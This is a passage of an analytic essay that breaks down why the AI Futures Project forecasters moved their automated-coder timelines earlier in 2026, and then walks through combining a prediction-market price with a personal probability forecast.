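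The forecasters gave several reasons for changing their forecasts. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and recent models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need an 80 per cent time horizon of one year of work instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Anthropic's coding tool had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue within nine months. They gave only a little weight to company researchers who expected automated research even sooner.

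Because the reasons are written down, an outsider can estimate how much each one mattered. In April the record was 1.5 hours, about 12 doublings short of three years of work, which is about 6,000 hours. On a plain exponential trend, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months, so the shorter doubling time accounts for most of the revision. The forecasters' own model lets growth speed up, so its dates differ. Opus 4.6 also counts twice, once as a point on the trend and once as a reason to lower the requirement. That may be legitimate, since the trend measures how fast models are improving and the requirement is how much improvement is necessary, but anyone who thinks METR's figure for that model was too high by chance should discount both.

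In August the AI Futures Project added two more methods, one extrapolating AI company revenue and the other extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers at the laboratories. For the second, Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20 times, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess then takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, reaching 20 would take about 44 months.

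All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of a simple version before setting his numbers.

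The August update also changed the question, as the forecasters openly stated. The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this. A reader who compares the dates before and after the update could mistake a shift caused by the new wording for a response to news about AI.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their timelines later after publishing *AI 2027*, then earlier in 2026. In an exchange below one of their posts about whether they should also expect to become more certain, one forecaster replied that uncertainty should shrink on average, but could easily grow if progress turned out slower, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years.

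### Adding a market price to a forecast

A market price can improve a forecast if the forecaster treats it as one input. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will be able to do most office work within two years, and a contract on some company announcing AGI by then costs 40 cents.

1. **Match the question.** The contract pays for an announcement, so she has to connect the two events. She thinks an announcement is 90 per cent likely if AI can do the work, and 20 per cent likely if it can't.

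2. **Correct the price.** If the platform pays no interest and she could earn 4 per cent elsewhere, a price of 40 cents is consistent with a chance of anywhere from 35 to 43 per cent. A simple reading is 40 per cent. The implied chance that AI can do the work is then (40 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 29 per cent, with a range of about 22 to 33. If she thought false announcements were 30 per cent likely instead of 20, it would be 17 per cent, so the link between the questions matters more than the interest.

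3. **Weight it.** With equal weights, her 20 per cent and the market's 29 average to 24. A thinly traded contract deserves less weight, and so does one that required a shaky conversion. If she had already looked at the price when she chose 20 per cent, she should leave it there. When one of the numbers is very small, averaging log-odds may be safer than averaging percentages. For forecasts of 1 and 20 per cent, it gives 5 per cent instead of 10.5.

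4. **Record the reason.** She writes down the date, both numbers, the weights and what would change her mind. For each later revision, she notes whether it came from new evidence, the passage of time, a change in the question or second thoughts.

Recording her own forecast separately from the market's helps a forecaster most when news arrives. Suppose a benchmark result with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises her own forecast from 20 to 33 per cent and the market's implied probability from 29 to 40 per cent. She can average the two new figures to get 37 per cent. If she instead treated the market's rise as further evidence for her own forecast, she would multiply her odds by another 1.7 and reach 45 per cent, which counts the same benchmark result twice.
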